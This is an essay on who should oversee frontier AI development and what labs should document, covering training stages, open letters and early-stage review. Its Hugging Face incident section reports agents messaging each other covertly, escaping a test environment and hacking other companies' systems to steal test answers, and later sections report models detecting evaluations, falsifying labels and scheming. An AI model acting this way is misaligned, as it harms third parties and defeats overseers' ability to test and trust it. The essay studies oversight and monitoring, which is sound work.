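# Oversight of Frontier AI Development in Laboratories: Who Should Share It and What Should Be Documented

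## How a frontier model is developed, and the words used for checking it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, answer medical questions and translate a contract, whereas older AI systems mostly did a single job. A model can lose its frontier status as better ones are developed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier as long as its performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. California's SB 53, a 2025 state law, instead uses the amount of computing used in training, with a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations. Brundage and colleagues prefer capability because it is more directly related to risk.

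Few companies work at this level. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another in March 2026 on Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers. Under the usual rating formula, a 22-point gap means that voters prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 53% of the time. The Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek were slightly behind.

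Frontier AI companies publish a good deal about their finished products but much less about how they make them. Following one model from the first plan to daily use is the easiest way to see what they leave out.

### The stages of development

Senior researchers and executives begin work on a model by deciding how large it will be, how much computing power to use, which text and code to train it on, and when to start. Outsiders rarely hear about these decisions. For example, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, planned to start training its next model in November 2026 but postponed the start to January because it wanted better security and alignment first (alignment is the work of making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend). The public knows this only because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided to write about it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining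 Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on the forum LessWrong.

Pre-training comes next. The model processes an enormous body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Engineers track progress by the loss, which is the average of −log p over all the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

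During the run, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular points in its training. Staff can test a checkpoint separately or go back to it if the run goes wrong. The team in charge decides from day to day whether to carry on, change a setting or stop. Outsiders normally see none of this. Labs rarely share even their loss figures, as Kaplan (2026) remarked in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when publishing Anthropic's. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, was replying to OpenAI, which had released its own figures, going back to GPT-3.5, a month earlier. Both companies showed a trend over time, which is useful but tells outsiders much less than they would learn from watching a run in progress.

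After pre-training, a model can continue a text fluently, but it needs post-training to become a good assistant. Much of this stage is reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to Kaplan, this is where models learn to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless. Research teams decide what to reward and what the model should refuse. They can also make several versions from the same pre-trained model. OpenAI produces "helpful-only" versions, which answer any request, including harmful ones, so that testers can find out what the model can do when it does not refuse. Outsiders cannot learn anything about post-training from published loss figures, because pre-training loss does not depend on it.

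Testing continues throughout development but is heaviest in the weeks before release. The company's own staff run most of the tests. They decide which checkpoint to test, for which dangers, and what result would be bad enough to hold the model back. Some outsiders also test models at this stage, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the terms in unusual detail. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outside organisations early checkpoints before release. For GPT-5, these organisations tested, among other things, whether the model could carry out cyberattacks, help plan laboratory work in biology, or deceive the people checking it. Some testers could read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, which can reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose.

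The testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. Under the contract excerpts printed with the article, even the output of an unreleased model is confidential. An outside group may therefore know a great deal about a checkpoint months before the public learns of it, and the public account will be in wording that the company has approved. Brundage and colleagues report that tests by the British and American government AI institutes have still found safety problems that developers fixed before release. But they also observe that developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

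Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, which often begins before the public has access. Managers decide who may use the model and what it may touch, including the company's code and the machines that train other models. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview. Outsiders had no means of testing the model at the time, and the first outside organisations received it in April. Anthropic later reported in *When AI builds itself* that the median answer was that staff produced about four times as much with the model as they would have with no AI, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Some models may never be released, and Brundage and colleagues point out that harm can arise without any outside release.

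Release is the stage the public sees. Executives decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards, and whether to publish its weights. Anyone can download, test and alter an open-weight model, and the company cannot recall the copies. With a closed-weight model, the company keeps the weights and lets customers send requests to its servers. Outsiders mostly scrutinize closed models by sending such requests and studying the answers.

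People often confuse three kinds of document that matter here. A system card (some companies write "model card") describes what a model can do at its release, how the company tested it, and what went wrong in the tests. A risk report is a company's written argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its models are and why. A safety framework is a policy, written in advance, that states which dangerous capabilities the company will look for and what it will do if it finds them. Under OpenAI's framework, called the Preparedness Framework, the company had to test whether a malicious person could retrain its open-weight model gpt-oss to reach the level labeled "High" in biology or cyberattacks. Before releasing the model, OpenAI's staff tried to retrain it to that level themselves, and outside experts reviewed their method. In the system card and an accompanying paper, the company recorded which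 of the experts' recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest.

That is good practice, and it was voluntary. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, yet Amodei conceded in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, singled out that line as the most telling in the essay. Readers can judge what a system card includes, but they need another source of information to judge what the company left out.

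During operation, the stage after release, the company watches for misuse, repairs faults, connects the model to new tools and sometimes replaces it with a retrained version. These decisions are continual, and product and security teams make most of them. Outsiders can test the product on a given day, but they do not see the company's usage records and may not know that the product has changed. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding about a model can become misleading within days or weeks.

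### Supervision, oversight and regulation

All through these stages people check the work, and the ordinary words for checking are loose enough to cause real confusion.

Supervision is day-to-day direction and checking by the people in charge of the work. A manager who reads a colleague's code before it is merged is supervising. An engineer at Anthropic supervised Claude after a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, giving it access to the computing cluster and directing it to find the cause. Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting in about two hours, a job that the company says would normally take two to three days.

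Oversight means that people outside a chain of command check both the work and those who supervise it. They may belong to the same company, provided they do not answer to the people they check. More often the term brings to mind outsiders such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team studied internal performance data, computing and staffing figures and staff surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models. An overseer can still see much more than the public does. Anthropic had a redaction right, a contractual power to remove information from the published report, and used it. According to METR's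 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that the team had found most informative, though METR could freely state its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had been made.

Regulation consists of rules that a public authority makes and can enforce. For example, California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law applies whether or not a company agrees to it, whereas METR was at Anthropic because Anthropic had invited it.

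Oversight and regulation can overlap. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would include embedded evaluators, who are members of an outside body working inside a laboratory with access to its systems and staff. Anthropic already has some voluntarily. If a law required them, the evaluators would still do the overseeing, but the company could not remove them. Oversight needs rules in any case, whether from regulation or another source. Brundage and colleagues insist that an audit is of little use without meaningful standards to audit against.

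Companies do not keep to this usage. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how well the actions of AI agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, using tools as they go) "are overseen". This largely refers to staff and software watching the company's own agents, and most of that is supervision. A company can do more of it, and do it very well, without any outsider learning anything.

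Two further words come from auditing. To verify a claim is to confirm that it is true, for example by checking that a training run used as much computing power as the developer stated. To evaluate a model or its developer is to measure or analyse what it is like. Outsiders can evaluate a released model without the developer's help, but they can seldom verify a claim about its training unless the developer gives them access to its records.

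### Who should share oversight, and what they need in writing

Since a 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause, much of the public argument has been about whether to halt development. But a halt, a limit on its pace and a promise to test carefully all require someone to be able to tell whether the company is doing what it said. Who, inside and outside the company, should share the oversight of a model during development, and what must the company write down at each stage for that oversight to work?

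The questions of who should share oversight and what should be documented need to be answered together. An evaluator who arrives months after a decision can check it only if someone recorded the decision and the reasons for it. Even the fullest records do little good if only the people who wrote them may read them.

Both questions get harder as AI systems take over the research. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. In September, the company reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development tasks, with people giving high-level direction. Waldvogel (2026), in *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude is taking over the work*, reported that the figure had been zero in February and that Claude never worked without a human in the loop. OpenAI says its agents now do three days' work for every day its human researchers put in, according to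 Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people there still set the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

Speed is part of the difficulty for whoever shares the oversight. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Even at the lower end, models improve more during an 11-week review than they used to. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it, and that expectation concerns its own engineers, who are there every day.

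The records also change when an agent, rather than a person, designs an experiment. An evaluator can ask a person to explain the design, but an agent's reasons may survive only in a log of its work, if the company keeps one. The employee nominally in charge may not be able to supply any reasons that are missing.

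## What the open letters on AI development asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), the letter that began the argument about halting development, is as much about oversight as about a halt. The institute is a nonprofit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The letter called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key developers. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if companies could not arrange the pause quickly.

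During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would together write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also wanted governments to set up regulators dedicated to AI, track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, and make companies liable for harm.

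The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" has no agreed meaning. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy, so that the pause could apply above some threshold, but gave no number. Other AI research and products already on the market would not be affected. The FAQ says that six months is too short for other countries to catch up, but it also concedes that the reforms in the letter would take longer than that. The pause was meant to give companies time to negotiate, and the letter does not specify what should happen if they were still negotiating when it ended.

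The institute's staff drafted the text with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures in the first week, including those of Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total eventually reached 31,810. Some early signatures were malicious fakes, so the institute tightened its checks.

No company paused. A year later Aguirre (2024), the institute's executive director, wrote in *The Pause Letter* that if anything they had sped up. Aguirre could point to more action by governments: a US executive order (since revoked) directing developers to share safety test results with the government, a declaration by 28 countries at the first global AI safety summit, and the European Parliament's approval of the EU AI Act. Governments did take up parts of the letter's oversight programme, but it is hard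 to know how much of this the letter caused.

The paper *Coordinated Pausing* proposes halting development when tests find dangerous capabilities, rather than on a set date. It notes that the earlier calls for a moratorium were not linked to testing in this way. It also cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

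The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did sign a different text two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, as Time reported. This one-sentence statement calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, but it does not commit anyone to oversight.

### Could an audit show safety "beyond a reasonable doubt"?

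Criminal courts apply the standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt" to something that has already happened, whereas a claim that an AI system is safe covers everything the system will do in future, including in situations nobody has thought of. Tests can find failures, but they are much weaker evidence that none remain.

A model that passes every test may still fail often in use. If an auditor runs n independent tests and the model passes them all, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n, where p is the model's true failure rate. That chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n. A million passed tests therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about three in a million. A model that answered a billion requests a day could have a rate just below that and fail nearly 3,000 times a day. Most of those failures might be trivial, but the institute was worried about catastrophes, and even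 one would be unacceptable.

Even this assumes, in the auditor's favor, that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi quotes Xerxes, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind: "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters."

The best reply is that the institute never meant certainty. As precedent for its standard, the letter cites the OECD's AI principles, which require that systems "do not pose unreasonable safety risk". Regulators in other industries routinely work to similar standards. They certify airliners that could conceivably crash, and Aguirre credits the US aviation regulator with making air travel both convenient and safe. An AI auditor could likewise check narrow claims, for example that a model cannot help a novice make a particular pathogen, or that it cannot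 get out of the computers it runs on. A standard of proof also determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In a criminal trial that is the prosecution, and here it would be the developer. The Future of Life Institute made this explicit six months after the letter in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), where it recommended that developers should have to prove their systems safe before they could get a licence to deploy them.

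This reply makes the audit workable, but only by abandoning the original wording. A system can pose no unreasonable risk even when there is considerable reasonable doubt about its safety. Auditors could probably apply the OECD's standard to named harms if someone set the acceptable level of risk in advance. Nobody can currently show that a general-purpose model is safe beyond reasonable doubt, so a pause that lasted until somebody did would in practice be a ban.

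Narrow claims can also be wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a supposedly sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). An auditor who had relied on OpenAI's word that the environment was sealed would have been mistaken.

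### Oversight without a slowdown

Some critics want the laboratories to show outsiders more of their work but make no demands about its speed. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. Bengio, Russell and fellow AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton endorsed the letter.

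The signatories argued that companies know a great deal that the public does not about what their systems can do and how well their protective measures work, and have only weak obligations to share it. Employees could disclose this information, but broad confidentiality agreements stop them. Ordinary whistleblower laws offer little help because they protect people who report illegal activity, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

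They asked AI companies, not governments, for four commitments:

- to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and not to punish critics through their vested economic benefits;
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise;
- to let staff raise such concerns openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
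- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The signatories also made a concession. Once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should try it before going public.

Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, explained that the principles should work without anyone having to trust the company to handle a concern properly by itself. The week before the letter, OpenAI had taken a different approach by announcing a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its current board members, VentureBeat reported. Such a committee can listen to staff, but it cannot be the independent organisation the signatories wanted.

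Unlike the other letters, this one addresses how information gets out of a company when its managers would rather withhold it. Employee reporting is still a limited form of oversight, because employees can report only what they know.

### A conditional prohibition

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a conditional prohibition on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would remain until the public strongly supports going ahead and scientists broadly agree that developers can do so safely and keep control. Unlike the pause letter, the statement sets no minimum length for the ban and no threshold that people could at least try to turn into a number.

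The superintelligence statement appeared on 22 October 2025 with an unusual mix of signatories. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, alongside Hinton and Steve Wozniak. The Center for AI Safety soon counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. The Future of Life Institute later recorded 134,015, about four times as many as for the pause letter. thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* cited the institute's own polling, in which 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo.

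The statement addresses no particular government or company. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, objected that it gave no detail on how to carry out a prohibition, which would be difficult. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. Both are right, since the signatures were good evidence of public feeling but an overseer could do nothing with the text.

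No government has enacted the prohibition. Enforcing it would require deciding when an ordinary training run becomes the development of superintelligence, and judging whether scientists had reached a consensus. The statement does not specify who would do either.

### Pacing

Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of progress without halting it. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the best-known letter on the subject, published on 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to back international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to start pacing. They wrote that society may need the option to buy time, that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist.

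The 2026 letter had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). They included Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. akrolsmir copied the list that day and counted 267 anonymous signatures, a little under a quarter (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Almost half of the signatories to the 2024 letter had withheld their names, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. Nanda also signed the 2026 letter, which had 1,324 signatories by early August, according to the programmer Willison.

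Andrew Trask compared the early signatures with headcounts on LinkedIn and found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The signatories did not all want the same thing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he thinks a plan is better than a panicked response to a crisis. Ball, by then at OpenAI, signed because he thinks the world needs a plan for how to slow AI down if it ever has to, which is close to what he had found missing from the superintelligence statement.

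Critics responded at once. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said of the chief executives who had signed, "They could just stop." Sinofsky has a point, since OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But one company's partial pause does not restrain its competitors, and outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's own account of it.

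Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, also criticized the letter. He thought it understated the danger, and asked how stronger oversight would solve the problem at all. thezvi answered that oversight helps on the margin, and that the letter presents it as necessary without implying that it would be enough. That seems the better reading, because finding a dangerous model does not make it safe, but people need to know about a danger before they can respond to it.

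That week OpenAI and Google also joined a letter led by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, which urged the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to decline. The letter's request is compatible with pacing in principle, but pacing would be harder to enforce if anyone could download a frontier model and develop it further.

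In September, five state legislators went further than the employees had. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on all frontier laboratories to immediately set up a pacing framework that they would negotiate jointly and that third parties could verify. Later that month, major developers backed Amodei's call to slow down. The White House, to which the employees had addressed their request, was unmoved. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) described it and its allies as isolated in insisting that development must accelerate without government ground rules.

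### A verdict on one company

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges. The organisers' main example, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), is that in February Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

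The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Soares also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. People with such different views could agree on a criticism of Anthropic more easily than on a remedy. The statement's only request is that "we" reject the company's attempt to amass power, and it includes no call for a pause or an auditor.

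More than 1,000 people had signed within a week. The share offering went ahead and raised more than $81 billion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. Anthropic had answered similar criticism in September by claiming to have some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, City AM reported in *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Anyone can check the change to the written policy, but outsiders have no good way to judge whether the safeguards work, because Anthropic holds the evidence.

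### Overseers and documents in the letters

The four demands would affect the same plan in different ways. Suppose a company intends to start training a larger model in January. A six-month pause beginning that month would delay the start until July. A prohibition on superintelligence would let the company start on time unless the model counted as superintelligence, in which case it might never be allowed to start. Pacing might let the company start with less computing power, or after a fixed delay. Oversight alone would let it start on schedule, with outsiders checking the work.

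| Letter | Demand | Overseer named | Documents asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, pause letter, March 2023 | Pause, plus oversight | Independent outside experts; new regulators | Shared safety protocols |
| Center for AI Safety, extinction statement, May 2023 | None of the four | None | None |
| *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, June 2024 | Oversight without a slowdown | Boards, regulators and an independent expert organisation, to receive staff concerns | None |
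| Future of Life Institute, superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Conditional prohibition | None | None |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Tools for pacing later | None | None |
| Bores and colleagues, September 2026 | Pacing | Unspecified third parties | A jointly negotiated pacing framework |
| *The MisAnthropic Statement*, November 2026 | None of the four | None | None |

The last column has only two entries, both of them rules for future work. None of these letters asks a company to keep its test results or to record who approved a training run and why.

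*Pacing the Frontier* did not specify interventions, and thezvi argues that doing so would have been a serious mistake because fewer people sign a letter with more explicit wording. That is probably true of any petition. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the letter, was more specific in a personal comment. He wanted companies to be more open about frontier training, internal deployment, the pace of progress, and their risks and safeguards, because the public and policymakers cannot make democratic decisions without that information.

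The letters also say little about when an overseer should become involved. The pause letter comes closest, quoting an earlier statement by OpenAI that it may at some point be important "to get independent review before starting to train future systems" and saying that this point has now come.

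## When in development oversight should begin

Independent review before training starts would be a big change, because most outsiders who test a frontier model see it only in the last weeks before release. Industry opinion has shifted toward earlier oversight, though. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to have the power to block the deployment of dangerous models. By November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to be able to block risky training as well.

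The argument for starting oversight before release has three premises: serious harm can arise while a company is training a model or using it internally, tests on the finished model cannot reveal or undo all that harm, and earlier checks would catch enough of it to be worthwhile. The evidence for the first two is fairly good, but whether the third is true depends largely on which checks are used.

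### Harm before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a company can endanger the public merely by having a powerful AI model. It therefore argues that safety testing before sale, which manufacturers use for cars and toys because the main danger is to the customer, does not suit these models. Thieves could steal the weights, or employees could misuse the model in secret. The model could also pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to computers outside the company, and it could start doing so during training.

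Theft is a particular problem because stopping work does not remove the risk. Withdrawing a model from customers ends the harm they could do with it, but a company that halts a training run still has the weights, which someone could steal. METR compares AI companies to laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which have to take strong security measures long before anyone makes a product.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, made a related argument about internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). It expected AI companies to use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else could use them. It was particularly concerned that a misaligned system might do so much of the research on its successors that people lost control of them, or that a company might gain enormous power from capabilities that outsiders did not know it had.

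An obvious objection to starting oversight earlier in development is that release multiplies the danger. A company has thousands of staff and knows who they are, whereas a released model may have many millions of users, some of them criminals. METR accepts much of this. It agrees that testing before release prevents many harms, including cybercrime by customers, and does not want companies to stop this testing. Its article described no actual case in which an unreleased model had hurt anyone, but one occurred eighteen months later.

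### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI traced the break-in at Hugging Face mainly to a research model that it had never planned to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's commercial models. Release testing would not have caught the problem, because none was planned for this model.

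The first signs appeared during training. In May, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate began leaving messages for one another, and some reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July, the agents' activity took down an internal service. Security staff opened an incident the next day, closed the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt the service. Cybersecurity testing then resumed. The leaders handling the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating, or why it mattered.

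The break-in happened during those tests. The agents were working on 898 hacking exercises, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed with one another. Some agents couldn't find solutions, so they searched other companies' systems for them. From 10 July, they gained access to dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then broke into OpenAI's own network and had administrator access to a research cluster by 19 July, the day OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm. Some agents recognised that the hacking was wrong and refused to join in. Most of the others already had the answers they needed but carried on because they misunderstood how OpenAI would mark the test.

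OpenAI first stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could run code or reach the internet, and quarantined the research model's weights. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. The pause was partial, since smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

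The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour independently. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, reported that the outside review was limited to 7–13 July. The public has only OpenAI's account of the training in May and June, when someone could most easily have stopped this behaviour.

The incident was not unique. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. Nobody died at Hugging Face, and OpenAI's customers lost no data, but the incident shows that an unreleased model can seriously harm another company. Concluding that such a model could cause a catastrophe still requires extrapolation, though it is less speculative than it was in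 January 2025.

### What a test of the finished model can miss

A test just before release cannot undo a theft or break-in that has already happened, and it can also fail to reveal what the finished model is like.

One reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Apollo tested a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for three days before its release in September 2026. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in 41–51% of samples it also mentioned that it might be in a test. Given this and the short time available, Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* concludes that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. When Apollo assessed Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon in October, the model was asked whether it was in an evaluation and wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought".

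Apollo is especially worried about scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides its intentions or abilities from them. It argues in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) that a scheming model can get through tests of the final checkpoint only if it avoids flagrant misbehavior while people are watching and its reasoning is too hard to follow for anyone to work out how it would act in other circumstances. Earlier checkpoints are useful if the model was clumsier at hiding misbehavior, or its reasoning was easier to read, before training finished.

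Testing only the final model may not reveal whether training removed deception found in an earlier checkpoint. If a checkpoint in March was deceptive, further training could teach the model to stop deceiving people, or only to stop where they can see it. A test of the final model in June may give the same result in both cases, so the earlier deception is still a reason for concern even though the company releases only the final model.

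That is a reason to look at earlier checkpoints, but it is not evidence that anyone would find a schemer there. Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge outside an experiment. The second premise does not depend on finding one, because three days of testing a model that often suspects it is being tested is a weak basis for confidence, whatever its goals.

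### What an assessment of a training run would examine

As a remedy, Apollo proposes the training-run assessment, an in-depth study of how post-training shaped the model's behavior. It could take three forms.

A checkpoint test applies the same tests to several checkpoints from one training run. Suppose a model deceives its evaluators in 1% of tests at the start of post-training, 12% in the middle and none at the end. Testing only the final checkpoint would miss the earlier deception. The company can run the tests and share the results, or let evaluators query the checkpoints directly. Apollo prefers direct access because it lets evaluators investigate anything odd. In 2025, Apollo found that an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 engaged in more strategic deception than any frontier model it had previously studied. It later compared that snapshot with another Opus 4 checkpoint in *More capable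 models are better at in-context scheming*.

A data inspection covers the example answers and tasks used in training, the programs that scored the model's attempts, and the attempts themselves. These records can show whether a model that cheats on an evaluator's test also cheated in training. If it did, and the scoring program rewarded it, the company has been teaching it to cheat. The records can also help locate the cause. One bad set of examples is easy to remove, but a slight pressure to cheat across hundreds of tasks is much harder to correct.

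The third form, a process review, examines the decisions that staff made during the run. Suppose staff notice alarming reasoning in a model's chain of thought and add some training examples with nicer reasoning. That may be sensible, but if they do it 20 times, they may have trained the model to write reassuring things without changing how it thinks. Reviewers can't tell from the final checkpoint how often this happened, so they would need a log of what staff saw and what they did about it.

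All this would expose some of the industry's most valuable secrets. Training data is mostly valuable in bulk, so evaluators could work on the company's own machines, with strict limits on how much they could take away. Algorithmic secrets are harder to protect because they can be short enough for an evaluator to remember. For those, Apollo falls back on non-disclosure agreements. It suggests beginning with old training runs, or with only the data used between two checkpoints that behave very differently. It also admits that nobody yet knows how much such corrective training is too much. Apollo has an interest in the proposal because it intends to carry out these assessments itself, but it has been candid about the difficulties.

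### Whether earlier checks would justify their cost

The Hugging Face incident is a good test of the third premise because several checks could have applied before the break-in.

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the records of a training run that had contributed to the research model. As the run went on, agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training had reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised communication between agents had also increased. A data inspection would cover these records, and an inspector might have seen the trend in June.

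Monitoring could also have helped. OpenAI already used software to read the chains of thought of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run that software on these tests. It had also left off protections it uses in its products, and later found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual setup. Testers have a reason to remove such protections, since they want to know what a model can do without them, but their absence is also a reason to watch the model more closely. Finally, someone outside the research teams could have had the authority to keep the tests stopped after the outage until staff had established what the agents had been doing.

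OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate warrants caution because OpenAI did not have this system in July and tuned its monitors during the investigation to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved. The next incident may look different. People also saw warning signs in May, but this made no difference because the information did not reach those who needed it. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a run or approve its restart. For the most serious alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

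Most of these measures improve supervision, and a company can carry them out by itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, rightly says that internal teams know their own systems deeply and that outside assessments complement their work without replacing it. But a team that wants to restart its tests is badly placed to judge whether it should. An outsider could have asked in July what else the agents had been doing since May.

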